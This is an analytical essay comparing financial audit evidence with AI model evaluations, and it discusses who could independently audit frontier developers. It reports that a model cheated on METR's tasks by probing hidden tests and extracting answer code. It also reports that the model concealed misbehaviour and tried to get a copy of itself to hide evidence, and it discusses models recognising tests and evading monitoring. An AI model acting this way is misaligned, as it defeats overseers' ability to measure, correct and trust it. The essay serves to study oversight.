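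## Can evaluations of AI models bear the weight that audit evidence bears?

If the law did set such reporting requirements, someone would have to check the developers' reports. Most of the evidence would come from evaluations, which test what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do despite its safeguards. Financial auditors also rely on tests, and they look at only a small part of a company's records. They can draw broad conclusions from this limited testing because certain conditions hold, but most AI evaluations don't yet meet them.

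### How an auditor gathers evidence

The machine-tool maker's $1 billion of revenue consists of thousands of sales. To check one, the auditor starts with the entry in the books and looks for the customer's order, the signed delivery note and the payment at the bank. If there is no delivery note, the sale may not have happened. This tests whether recorded sales are real, but it can't reveal sales that the company left out. Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, an auditor looking for unrecorded sales has to work in the opposite direction, starting with the delivery notes and checking that each one has an entry in the books.

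The auditor also writes to outsiders, asking customers what they owe and banks what they hold. Under a newer PCAOB standard, published in the Federal Register (2023), auditors must confirm cash held by third parties or obtain equally good evidence directly from a knowledgeable outside source. Some letters ask the customer to reply only if the figure is wrong, so no reply may mean that the customer agrees or that nobody opened the letter. The PCAOB doesn't accept these letters as sufficient evidence on their own.

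Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence, evidence from an independent source is generally more reliable than the company's own records, and an original document is more reliable than a copy. Asking staff is never enough by itself to show that a control works. Observing them is also limited, because people may behave differently when an auditor is watching, and the auditor learns only about that moment. The PCAOB had warehouse staff counting stock in mind, but both limits also apply to evaluations of AI models.

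Auditors can't make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same kind. A Part I.A finding by PCAOB inspectors means that the firm lacked sufficient appropriate evidence when it signed its opinion (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). A firm can therefore fail an inspection even if the accounts it audited were right.

### What a clean sample of 59 shows

Suppose the machine-tool maker's finance department must compare each of 4,000 contracts with the shipping record. The auditor picks 59 contracts at random and finds that the department compared every one. If the department had skipped 5 per cent of all the contracts, the chance of this result would be 0.95 to the power of 59, or about 4.8 per cent. With a higher error rate, the chance would be lower still. So the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 5 per cent. With a sample of 58, the chance would be 5.1 per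 cent, slightly too high for that level of confidence.

Auditors test controls on small samples. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed six large international firms and found that their usual assumptions implied testing between 22 and 59 items per control. If a sample of 22 contains no errors, the auditor can be 90 per cent confident that the error rate is below 10 per cent. The firms typically plan on finding no errors. If one turns up, the auditor can enlarge the sample, look for another control that would have caught the error, or conclude that the control doesn't work and examine more of the underlying transactions.

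An error rate of almost 5 per cent is tolerable partly because a skipped comparison usually does no harm, since most of the contracts are correct anyway. The auditor also tests the sales directly and can examine the largest ones individually. Accounting errors are fairly easy to estimate because they add up in dollars. In an example from the PCAOB, an auditor checks 50 items out of 1,000 and finds overstatements of $3,000. The auditor multiplies this by 20 to estimate an overstatement of $60,000 for the whole account, then compares that with the largest error acceptable in the accounts. Evaluators of AI models have no similar way to average out a failure that helps someone build a weapon.

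The arithmetic works only if every contract had a chance of being picked. An auditor may sensibly choose the largest or most suspicious contracts instead, but the PCAOB does not allow the auditor to project those results to the rest. In many AI safety tests, the testers similarly write the requests they consider most dangerous. This is a good way to look for problems, but it doesn't produce a failure rate for ordinary use.

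### From 59 contracts to three million trials

The same reasoning applies to a model that passes every test. If the model fails on any one trial with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. So 300 clean trials show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100, and 3,000 show that it is below about 1 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million clean trials. If the model fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the same claim takes about 4.7 million trials.

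Whether a developer needs a failure rate as low as one in a million depends on which requests it is counting. At 200 million requests a day, that rate means 200 failures daily, but almost none of those requests come from people trying to make weapons. If a model receives 1,000 truly dangerous requests a year, then 3,000 trials on similar requests without a failure would suggest at most about one failure a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on the risk threshold, but 3,000 trials is a manageable number.

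Even three million trials may be affordable if each is a short question that costs a cent, for a total of $30,000. Trials in which a model works for hours could easily cost $10 each, or $30 million in all. Someone or something must also judge every answer. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess medical research, gives the 3/*n* rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and advises readers to check how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If an automated grader detects only half of a model's harmful answers, finding none in *n* trials supports an upper bound of 6/*n* on the rate of harmful answers, instead of 3/*n*.

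Making the trials resemble real use is harder. A tester who rewords 300 basic requests 10,000 times each has three million trials, but in some respects has tested only 300 ideas. Before release nobody knows exactly what users will ask, and their habits change once they have the model. Attackers cause the most trouble because they don't choose requests at random. Suppose a safeguard fails on one request in ten million. An attacker who finds that request can repeat it, vary it and share it, and may see a failure rate close to 100 per cent. A developer learns more about how well a safeguard resists determined attackers by measuring the skill and time needed to get past it than by counting failures.

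### Failing to find a dangerous ability

An evaluation can be strong evidence that a model is dangerous. If a model breaks into a well-protected computer once under fair conditions, it can do so. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't, because better instructions, better tools or more time might have led to success. Financial auditors face the same asymmetry, since it's easier to confirm a recorded sale than to prove that no sales are missing. But they can look for missing sales in delivery notes and bank statements, whereas evaluators have no separate record of a model's abilities to check.

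The difficulty remains when researchers measure the danger directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these, 77 could use the leading AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

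Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 who had the internet but no AI (6.6 per cent). Very few people in either group succeeded, so the similar rates are only weak evidence that AI was no help. The researchers had planned the trial expecting 18.8 per cent to succeed without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the 6.6 per cent rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent would require around 300 people in each group, four times as many as they had.

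Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have made people about a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than two and a half times as likely. Other results suggest a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. On growing cells, the task where AI seemed to help most, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other. The researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result would have had in a larger trial.

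How a safety committee should use this result depends on who has to prove what. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, propose treating an AI audit as a statistical test that starts from a presumption, as a court presumes innocence. If the committee presumes that the model is harmless until someone shows that it helps a beginner, the model passes, because the interval includes 1, meaning no effect. If the committee presumes that the model doubles a beginner's chances until someone rules that out, the model fails, because the interval also includes 2. Financial auditors work under the stricter kind of presumption, since they may not give a clean opinion merely because they found nothing wrong.

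The trial may also understate what the models could do. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. People with more practice might have got better help, though participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. They published it in February 2026, about six months after the last session, and by then developers had moved on to newer models. A trial like this one is far more realistic than a written test of biology, but a company that wants to release a model next month can't wait for one.

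### One test, three results

The results of some evaluations depend heavily on how the testers score them. In June 2026, METR (2026) used a set of software tasks to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in the same test setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark the work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

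METR then had to decide what to do with the tasks on which the model had cheated:

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three. A written rule could determine which figure to publish, as GAAP determines when a company can record a sale, and METR already has a standard method. But the rule wouldn't make the chosen figure accurate. The model might have solved some tasks without cheating, so counting cheating as failure may understate its ability, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Finding a flaw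 in a test environment is also a skill that a safety committee ought to know about.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend in AI progress and other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. This was a sensible use of the available evidence, but a financial auditor would need more. The PCAOB requires auditors who use a company's own information to test either that information or the controls over its accuracy and completeness.

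Mistakes in a test can also distort its scores. Suppose a benchmark, or standard set of test problems, has 500 coding tasks, and 50 of them reject correct solutions because their checks are badly written. A programmer who solved every task correctly would score 90 per cent. A model that scores 95 per cent has probably seen some of the expected answers during training, or found out what the faulty checks accept. The safety committee would see only the 95 per cent score unless somebody had audited the benchmark.

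### Tests that the model recognises

An auditor learns less from a stock count if the warehouse staff know when it will happen. AI models can often detect when they are being evaluated, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89 on the usual measure for this kind of task, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score, which means that, given one random transcript of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like about 89 per cent of the time.

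In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested did best. The study came out two months before Claude Mythos 5.2, so it doesn't show how well the latest models can do this, but the trend gives little reason to expect them to be worse.

The measurement has problems. Every model used as a judge, whichever company made it, rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use. Which model wrote a conversation explained about 11 per cent of the variation in the scores, when ideally it would explain none. A question that worked well for one model could also do little better than chance for another. Li and colleagues corrected for both problems. They also stress that they measured the ability to recognise a test when asked. A model with that ability may not consider whether it is being tested unless prompted, or act on what it concludes.

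The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several experiments. Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' internal signals to make them more or less aware of being in a test. This changed the models' safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Schoen and colleagues added or removed thoughts about evaluation in a model's written reasoning, which changed how often it took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues did something similar with reasoning models whose trained parameters are public, and found at most small effects on the answers.

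A safety committee can't simply discount test results by a fixed amount, because a test could either understate or exaggerate the danger. A model might behave well because it detects that it is being watched, or badly because it detects that the situation is simulated.

Auditors can visit a warehouse unannounced, and AI developers can do something similar by monitoring a model during real work. OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-5.6 Sol inside the company caught the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour. In one incident OpenAI reported, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that the monitoring had caught such behaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. But METR said it might be more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because they might have learned to hide them.

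An auditor who finds fewer errors in this year's accounts normally takes that as good news, but an AI auditor who finds fewer problems can't be sure it is. According to METR, pre-deployment tests cannot show whether a model has improved or has become better at evading monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

### What financial audits miss

Financial audits fail too, sometimes badly, and they can't be relied on to catch most fraud. WorldCom's internal auditors uncovered its fraud in 2002, after the outside firm, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. The company had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary running costs as investments, which inflated its profit. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members about the cases they have investigated. In recent surveys, outside auditors were the first to detect only about 3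 or 4 per cent of frauds, while tips exposed more than 40 per cent. These figures probably make audits look worse than they are, because many of the cases are thefts too small to affect the accounts as a whole.

Auditors struggle to detect fraud because someone is trying to mislead them. In the case of the side letter, the distributor's incomplete reply looked like good evidence from an independent source. The PCAOB doesn't expect auditors to be experts at spotting forged documents, but they must investigate when something suggests a document isn't authentic.

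Predicting failure is also difficult. US auditors must warn investors if they have substantial doubt that a company can stay in business for about another year. Lehman Brothers received a clean opinion in January 2008 and went bankrupt that September. Auditors have typically given a warning before only about half of US bankruptcies.

It would be unfair to reject evaluations just because they miss some dangers, since audits give only reasonable assurance and sometimes fail, yet investors still find them useful. This comparison is a limited defence of evaluations, because audits are weakest where someone is hiding the truth or where the question concerns an unusual future event. A safety committee has questions of both kinds, since it wants to know whether a model is concealing what it can do and whether deployment could lead to a catastrophe. Investors trust auditors mainly because they do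 well on many routine questions, such as whether the cash is in the bank, and AI auditing would need routine questions of its own.

### The claims an auditor could check now

AI companies already have many controls that an auditor could test by ordinary methods. For example, a company might say that only 40 named employees can copy a model's weights, the trained parameters that someone would need to steal to run the model elsewhere. The auditor can take the list of permissions directly from the system and compare it with the staff records. If the list still includes three people who left the company in March, the control has failed. The auditor can also pick 59 log entries at random and check that someone approved each access. To find copying that was never logged, the auditor can start from a separate record, such as the network's data on large transfers, and check the transfers against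 the log.

Auditors can check incident handling in the same way. If the monitoring system raised 600 serious alerts last year, the auditor can sample 59 of them and check whether somebody investigated each one within the company's deadline. Staff messages and complaints might reveal incidents that never became alerts. After the break-in at Hugging Face, an auditor would also want to check that a supposedly isolated test environment can't reach the internet, which takes some computer security skill but no theory of how AI models think.

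Brundage and colleagues recommend auditing the whole company, including its information security and how it makes safety decisions, since harm can arise even from a model that is never released outside the company. Cen and Alur argue that auditors should at least be able to put their own questions to a model and see its answers, but that such tests can't show whether the developer follows good practice.

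| The developer's claim | What the auditor can do | Can the auditor give an opinion now? |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved staff can copy the weights | Compare permissions with staff records, sample the logs, look for unlogged transfers | Yes |
| Staff investigated every serious alert on time | Sample the alerts, search other records for missing ones | Yes |
| The released model has the same safeguards as the tested one | Compare the two versions and their settings | Yes |
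| The model refused 99 per cent of requests in a stated test | Rerun the test and check a sample of the grading | Yes, for that test |
| The model can't help a beginner make a weapon | Try to get help from it, run trials with people | No; a failure to find help is weak evidence |
| Determined attackers can't get past the safeguards | Pay skilled people to try, record the time they need | No; the auditor can report only their effort and results |
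| The model behaves the same when nobody is testing it | Compare tests with monitored real use | No; the model may recognise both |
| The yearly chance of a catastrophe is below one in a million | Examine the reasoning and assumptions | No; there is no suitable population to sample |

A good result on the upper rows doesn't guarantee that the company is safe. An auditor may correctly report that the test environment was isolated in June, and a more capable model may escape it in August. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that each finding should state its assumptions and lapse when they no longer hold. A financial audit stays accurate longer because it covers a year that has already ended. Brundage and colleagues also think auditors can't yet achieve the top two of their four levels of assurance, so the lower rows are unlikely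 to move up soon.

Developers could move some of the lower claims up by making them narrower. An auditor could not verify that "the model can't help a beginner make a weapon", but could verify that "ten virologists, each with 100 hours and no safety filters, did not obtain a working procedure from the model". A committee learns less about the world from the second claim, but its directors know exactly what happened and can ask whether 100 hours was enough.

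Accountants already have a type of report that would suit evaluations of dangerous capabilities. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant carries out specified checks and reports the findings without giving an overall opinion. An AI auditor could sign an opinion on access rights, logs and incident handling, and attach a report of this kind on dangerous capabilities. The committee would then have to draw its own conclusion about the model, and readers would be less likely to mistake the auditor's signature for a finding that the model was safe.

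## Who would audit an AI developer, and who would check the auditors?

An auditor's approval of a developer's access controls helps a safety committee only if the directors have reason to trust the auditor. The machine-tool maker's directors can trust their auditors without checking much themselves, because state boards have licensed the auditors, federal law restricts what else the audit firm may sell to the company, and PCAOB inspectors examine some of the firm's audits. An AI developer's directors would be choosing among a few research groups and young companies, and would have to do most of this checking themselves.

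### The rules that followed Enron

In 2000, Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for consulting and other services. Upsetting Enron's managers could therefore cost Andersen $52 million a year. Carl Bass, one of the firm's specialists on difficult accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's accounting methods. Enron complained about him, and Andersen removed him from work on Enron. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. The next year a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and nearly all its employees.

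Sarbanes-Oxley restricted the kind of work behind the $27 million. An audit firm may no longer design its client's financial software, value its assets or run its internal audit, as Andersen had done at Enron. The Act also tries to stop auditors from growing too close to a client. The partner in charge must leave the audit after five years and stay off it for another five, although the firm may keep the client for decades. A firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. SEC rules also forbid auditors to own a client's shares or go into business with it.

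Licensing and liability give auditors something to lose. A certified public accountant has passed a national examination and worked under supervision, and a state board can revoke the licence. The PCAOB can also fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies. Investors can sue an auditor that approved false accounts for a share offering, and the auditor must then show that it investigated reasonably. In most other cases, investors must prove that the auditor knew of the fraud or was reckless, which is much harder.

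The audit committee now chooses the auditor, but the company still pays the $25 million fee, and an auditor that loses the client loses the fee. That is one reason Congress also created inspectors.

### How often inspectors find a bad audit

PCAOB inspectors pick some of a firm's audits and examine the evidence behind them. The usual measure of their findings is the share of inspected audits in which the firm had too little evidence for its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report the results that the PCAOB published in August 2026 for the six largest firms:

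| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| The four firms above, combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The Big Four accounting firms audit companies worth about 80 per cent of the US stock market, and smaller firms tend to do worse audits. Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB put the rate of deficient audits at 39 per cent for 2024. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) gives a rate of 66 per cent for audits of brokerage firms in 2025.

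Inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky, so these failure rates don't apply to audits in general. A deficient audit also doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, makes both points in *PCAOB Inspection Reports*. It has an interest in doing so, but both are correct.

The fall in 2025 is large enough to raise doubts. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that Ernst & Young's improvement would happen by chance about once in 6,000 times. If earlier trends had continued, the combined rate for the Big Four would have been 14 to 17 per cent, not 8. Ernst & Young attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The post suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient, but calls this speculation. The calculation treats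 the inspected audits as a random sample, so a change in how the PCAOB selects them could explain part of the fall.

Findings can also disappear before publication. A firm sees a draft of its report and has 30 days to contest it with the PCAOB's board, after which it can ask the SEC for a further review. The process is confidential, but a firm may tell its clients' audit committees what happened. The post suggests that committees ask their auditor which findings were in the draft but not in the final report. This question is useful and easy to ask, even for a director with no accounting skill.

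The suspicion arises partly because the PCAOB has had a turbulent two years. In July 2025 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, pushed out its chair, Erica Williams, according to Ho (2026), in *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*. The House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. In January 2026 the SEC named Demetrios Logothetis, a retired Ernst & Young partner, as chair and appointed three other new members. The 2026 budget fell by 9.4 per cent to $362.1 million, and the chair's pay by 52 per cent, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC approves PCAOB's 2026 budget with major cuts to spending* (2026). Atkins called the cuts fiscal discipline. In August the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other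 offices*.

Inspections are about to change. Logothetis wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audits and more on each firm's system of quality control, and the SEC approved amendments to the standard underlying that plan on 2 November 2026, according to Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. The change may prevent more bad audits, since a weak system can spoil hundreds of them, but it could also leave outsiders with fewer numbers like those in the table.

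An AI version of the PCAOB would face the same pressures. Its budget and board would depend on politicians, and the firms it inspected would lobby them. In financial auditing, though, investors can look up published rates for each audit firm going back years, and a law professor or a reporter can notice when the figures look odd. Nobody publishes comparable rates for the people who test AI models.

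### A few evaluators, working on the companies' terms

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, asked AI companies who had tested their models before release. OpenAI named five organisations, according to the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025): the US and UK government AI safety institutes and three private groups, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. A listed company that dismisses one Big Four audit firm can approach three others. A frontier developer has about the same number of choices, but most of the evaluators are small, and they specialise in different things.

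Outside evaluators often have little time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only a few days with its latest models, compared with several months for GPT-4. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had two days there at first and six in total after later visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident. A financial audit of a large company takes a team many months, and the auditors return every year already knowing the business.

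Private contracts set the terms for outside testing of AI systems. Brundage and colleagues observe that the public rarely sees these contracts, and that developers can influence when a test takes place, what it covers and what the testers publish. A financial auditor also negotiates a contract with its client, but the client can't negotiate away the PCAOB's standards for what the audit must include.

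METR avoids one of Andersen's problems by refusing payment for its assessments, but it still needs the companies' cooperation. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* explains that it accepts free access to models from the companies. The assessments it lists between March 2023 and September 2026 include 12 in partnership with a developer and three without any company involvement. Those three concern Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, whose weights anyone can download. If the model is closed, an evaluator who offends the developer may lose the chance to do the next assessment, even if it was never paid. An accounting firm has more protection, because a listed company that dismisses its auditor must find another and disclose the change.

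Large accounting firms could supply the missing staff, but they would bring their own conflicts of interest. In 2024, PwC announced that it would be the first company to resell ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for businesses. The SEC's independence rules bar an auditor from having such a relationship with a company whose accounts it audits. If the same rule applied to safety audits, some firms would have to give up either the audits or a profitable business selling AI products.

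### What the four assurance levels promise

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which are easiest to compare by applying each to the same claim, such as a developer's claim that it monitors all its staff's use of its newest model.

At level 1, the auditor would test the monitoring system with limited access and mostly accept the company's description of where the model runs. Brundage and colleagues consider this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for every frontier developer. At level 2, the auditor would see more private records, rely less on the company's statements and examine the organisation as a whole, including who reads the alerts. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.

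At level 3, the auditor would take still less for granted and so might have to establish independently that the logs are complete. At level 4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. In this example, that might mean proving that no unmonitored copy of the model is running on computers the auditor doesn't know about. Since neither level is feasible yet, Brundage and colleagues want companies and governments to fund research and trials.

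No accounting firm promises anything as strong as level 4, because an audit that gives reasonable assurance can still miss a well-hidden fraud. Level 2 is probably closer to what an audit committee gets now, and would be a large improvement for a safety committee. The paper's contributors include staff from the evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so the proposal comes partly from people who would do the audits. This doesn't make the levels a bad idea, but someone else should decide which level a company needs.

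### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with these three non-profit or independent groups and with Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. Staff from all four would work with OpenAI as "embedded assessors". OpenAI said the work would support its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

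| Assessor | What it will study | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the strength of its monitoring | The first study covers one training run; the terms of the monitoring study are preliminary |
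| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; it can publish results only on released models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce gives the clearest account of its terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information from the public report. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where Transluce can also take disputes.

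This last term is the closest the agreements come to an auditor's relationship with an audit committee. Directors will receive findings that the company has not edited, including any findings on unreleased models, which the public won't see. But the committee can judge only what the assessors examined, and OpenAI sets the limits on what they examine.

Critics compared the agreements with Altman's promise in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher fired by OpenAI,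 accused the company of quietly walking back its promise. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said assessors may ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance.

Interviews matter because documents contain only what somebody chose to write down. Apollo's terms allow it to interview OpenAI employees but limit what it can publish. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded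 Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential.

Financial auditors have a similar but stronger right. If a company won't let them see the evidence for an important figure, they must qualify their opinion or decline to give one, and the SEC does not accept accounts in either case. The company must therefore open its records or breach its legal duty to report. If Transluce writes that OpenAI refused it an important document, OpenAI may be somewhat embarrassed, but it can carry on as before.

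The four assessors also differ in how independent they are. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work for OpenAI, and he cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but its work still sounds more like advice to engineers than an audit. Apollo has researched training methods meant to stop models from scheming with OpenAI. It stress-tested those methods, which is better than having designed them, but a strict independence rule would at least require it to disclose the connection. The pilots' protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, according to the contents list of OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

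Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, argues that an independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say on so much. Mowshowitz welcomes valuable work by credible assessors that nobody forced on the company, but still concludes that Altman's promise remains unmet. His view seems about right. The pilots go deeper than most earlier outside testing, since Transluce's staff will read models' unedited reasoning. But they cover selected questions for a few months, so they fall short of the company-wide view that level 2 requires.

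### Who may call themselves an auditor?

The pilots may well satisfy the Accord, which leaves "auditor or evaluator" undefined. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) objects that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and outside review of the assessors' work. As her article discloses, Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance. A rule requiring accreditation would probably bring it customers, but her objection still holds. The Accord's wording would let a consultancy design a developer's controls and later certify them, which is the kind of arrangement Congress banned after Enron.

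Desai also observes that the work needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how attackers might abuse them, and assurance professionals, who know how to test controls and document evidence. Few people have both sets of skills. A licence based on an accounting examination would exclude most of the people who understand the models, so an AI audit would probably need a mixed team, with someone answerable for the whole report.

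Illinois created the first legal demand for such teams with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which became law in July 2026. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start on 1 January 2028. The Act also sets requirements for the auditor's access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

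Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reporting to verification. Unlike the Accord, the law requires developers to hire auditors. But a developer still writes the safety framework it has to follow, and the maximum first penalty is only 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company covered. A larger developer might decide that a fine costs less than a damaging audit, although the bad publicity could cost it more.

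California has concentrated on the auditors. In its 2025 form, AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out covered audits, and gave the public a way to report misconduct by enrolled auditors. An early version of SB 813 went further and had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, giving certified developers some protection in injury lawsuits. Enrolment makes it possible to find and remove bad auditors, but it doesn't establish that enrolled auditors are competent. Designation can do that if the state sets strict standards. But certifiers who compete for developers' business have a reason to be lenient, especially when a certificate helps the developer in court.

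### An experiment on who pays the auditor

None of these rules changes who chooses the auditor or who pays. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed both in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Many polluting plants there must hire an outside auditor each year to measure their emissions, and they used to choose and pay the auditors themselves. The researchers worked with the state regulator to try another system for two years on about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

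In the new system, the regulator assigned auditors to plants at random. A central fund paid them a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of honest measurements. Engineers returned to some plants soon after the audit and repeated the readings without warning the auditor. In the second year, accurate auditors also earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common form of air pollution. Independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The plants cut their emissions in response by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual spread between plants. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest people.

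The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without repeat measurements or better pay. It is still unusually good evidence that an auditor's honesty depends on the terms of employment. The Andersen case suggests the same, but it involved only one firm, whereas Duflo and colleagues compared hundreds of plants.

An AI version could be funded by a levy, as the PCAOB is. Thomson Reuters reports that public companies and brokers must contribute $306 million towards the PCAOB's 2026 budget, whether or not they like its inspections. If six frontier developers each paid $20 million a year into a fund, an independent body could spend the $120 million on audits and choose the auditor for each one. But there may be only three or four qualified groups, and some have worked closely with the developers, so choosing at random wouldn't keep auditors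 and developers apart for long.

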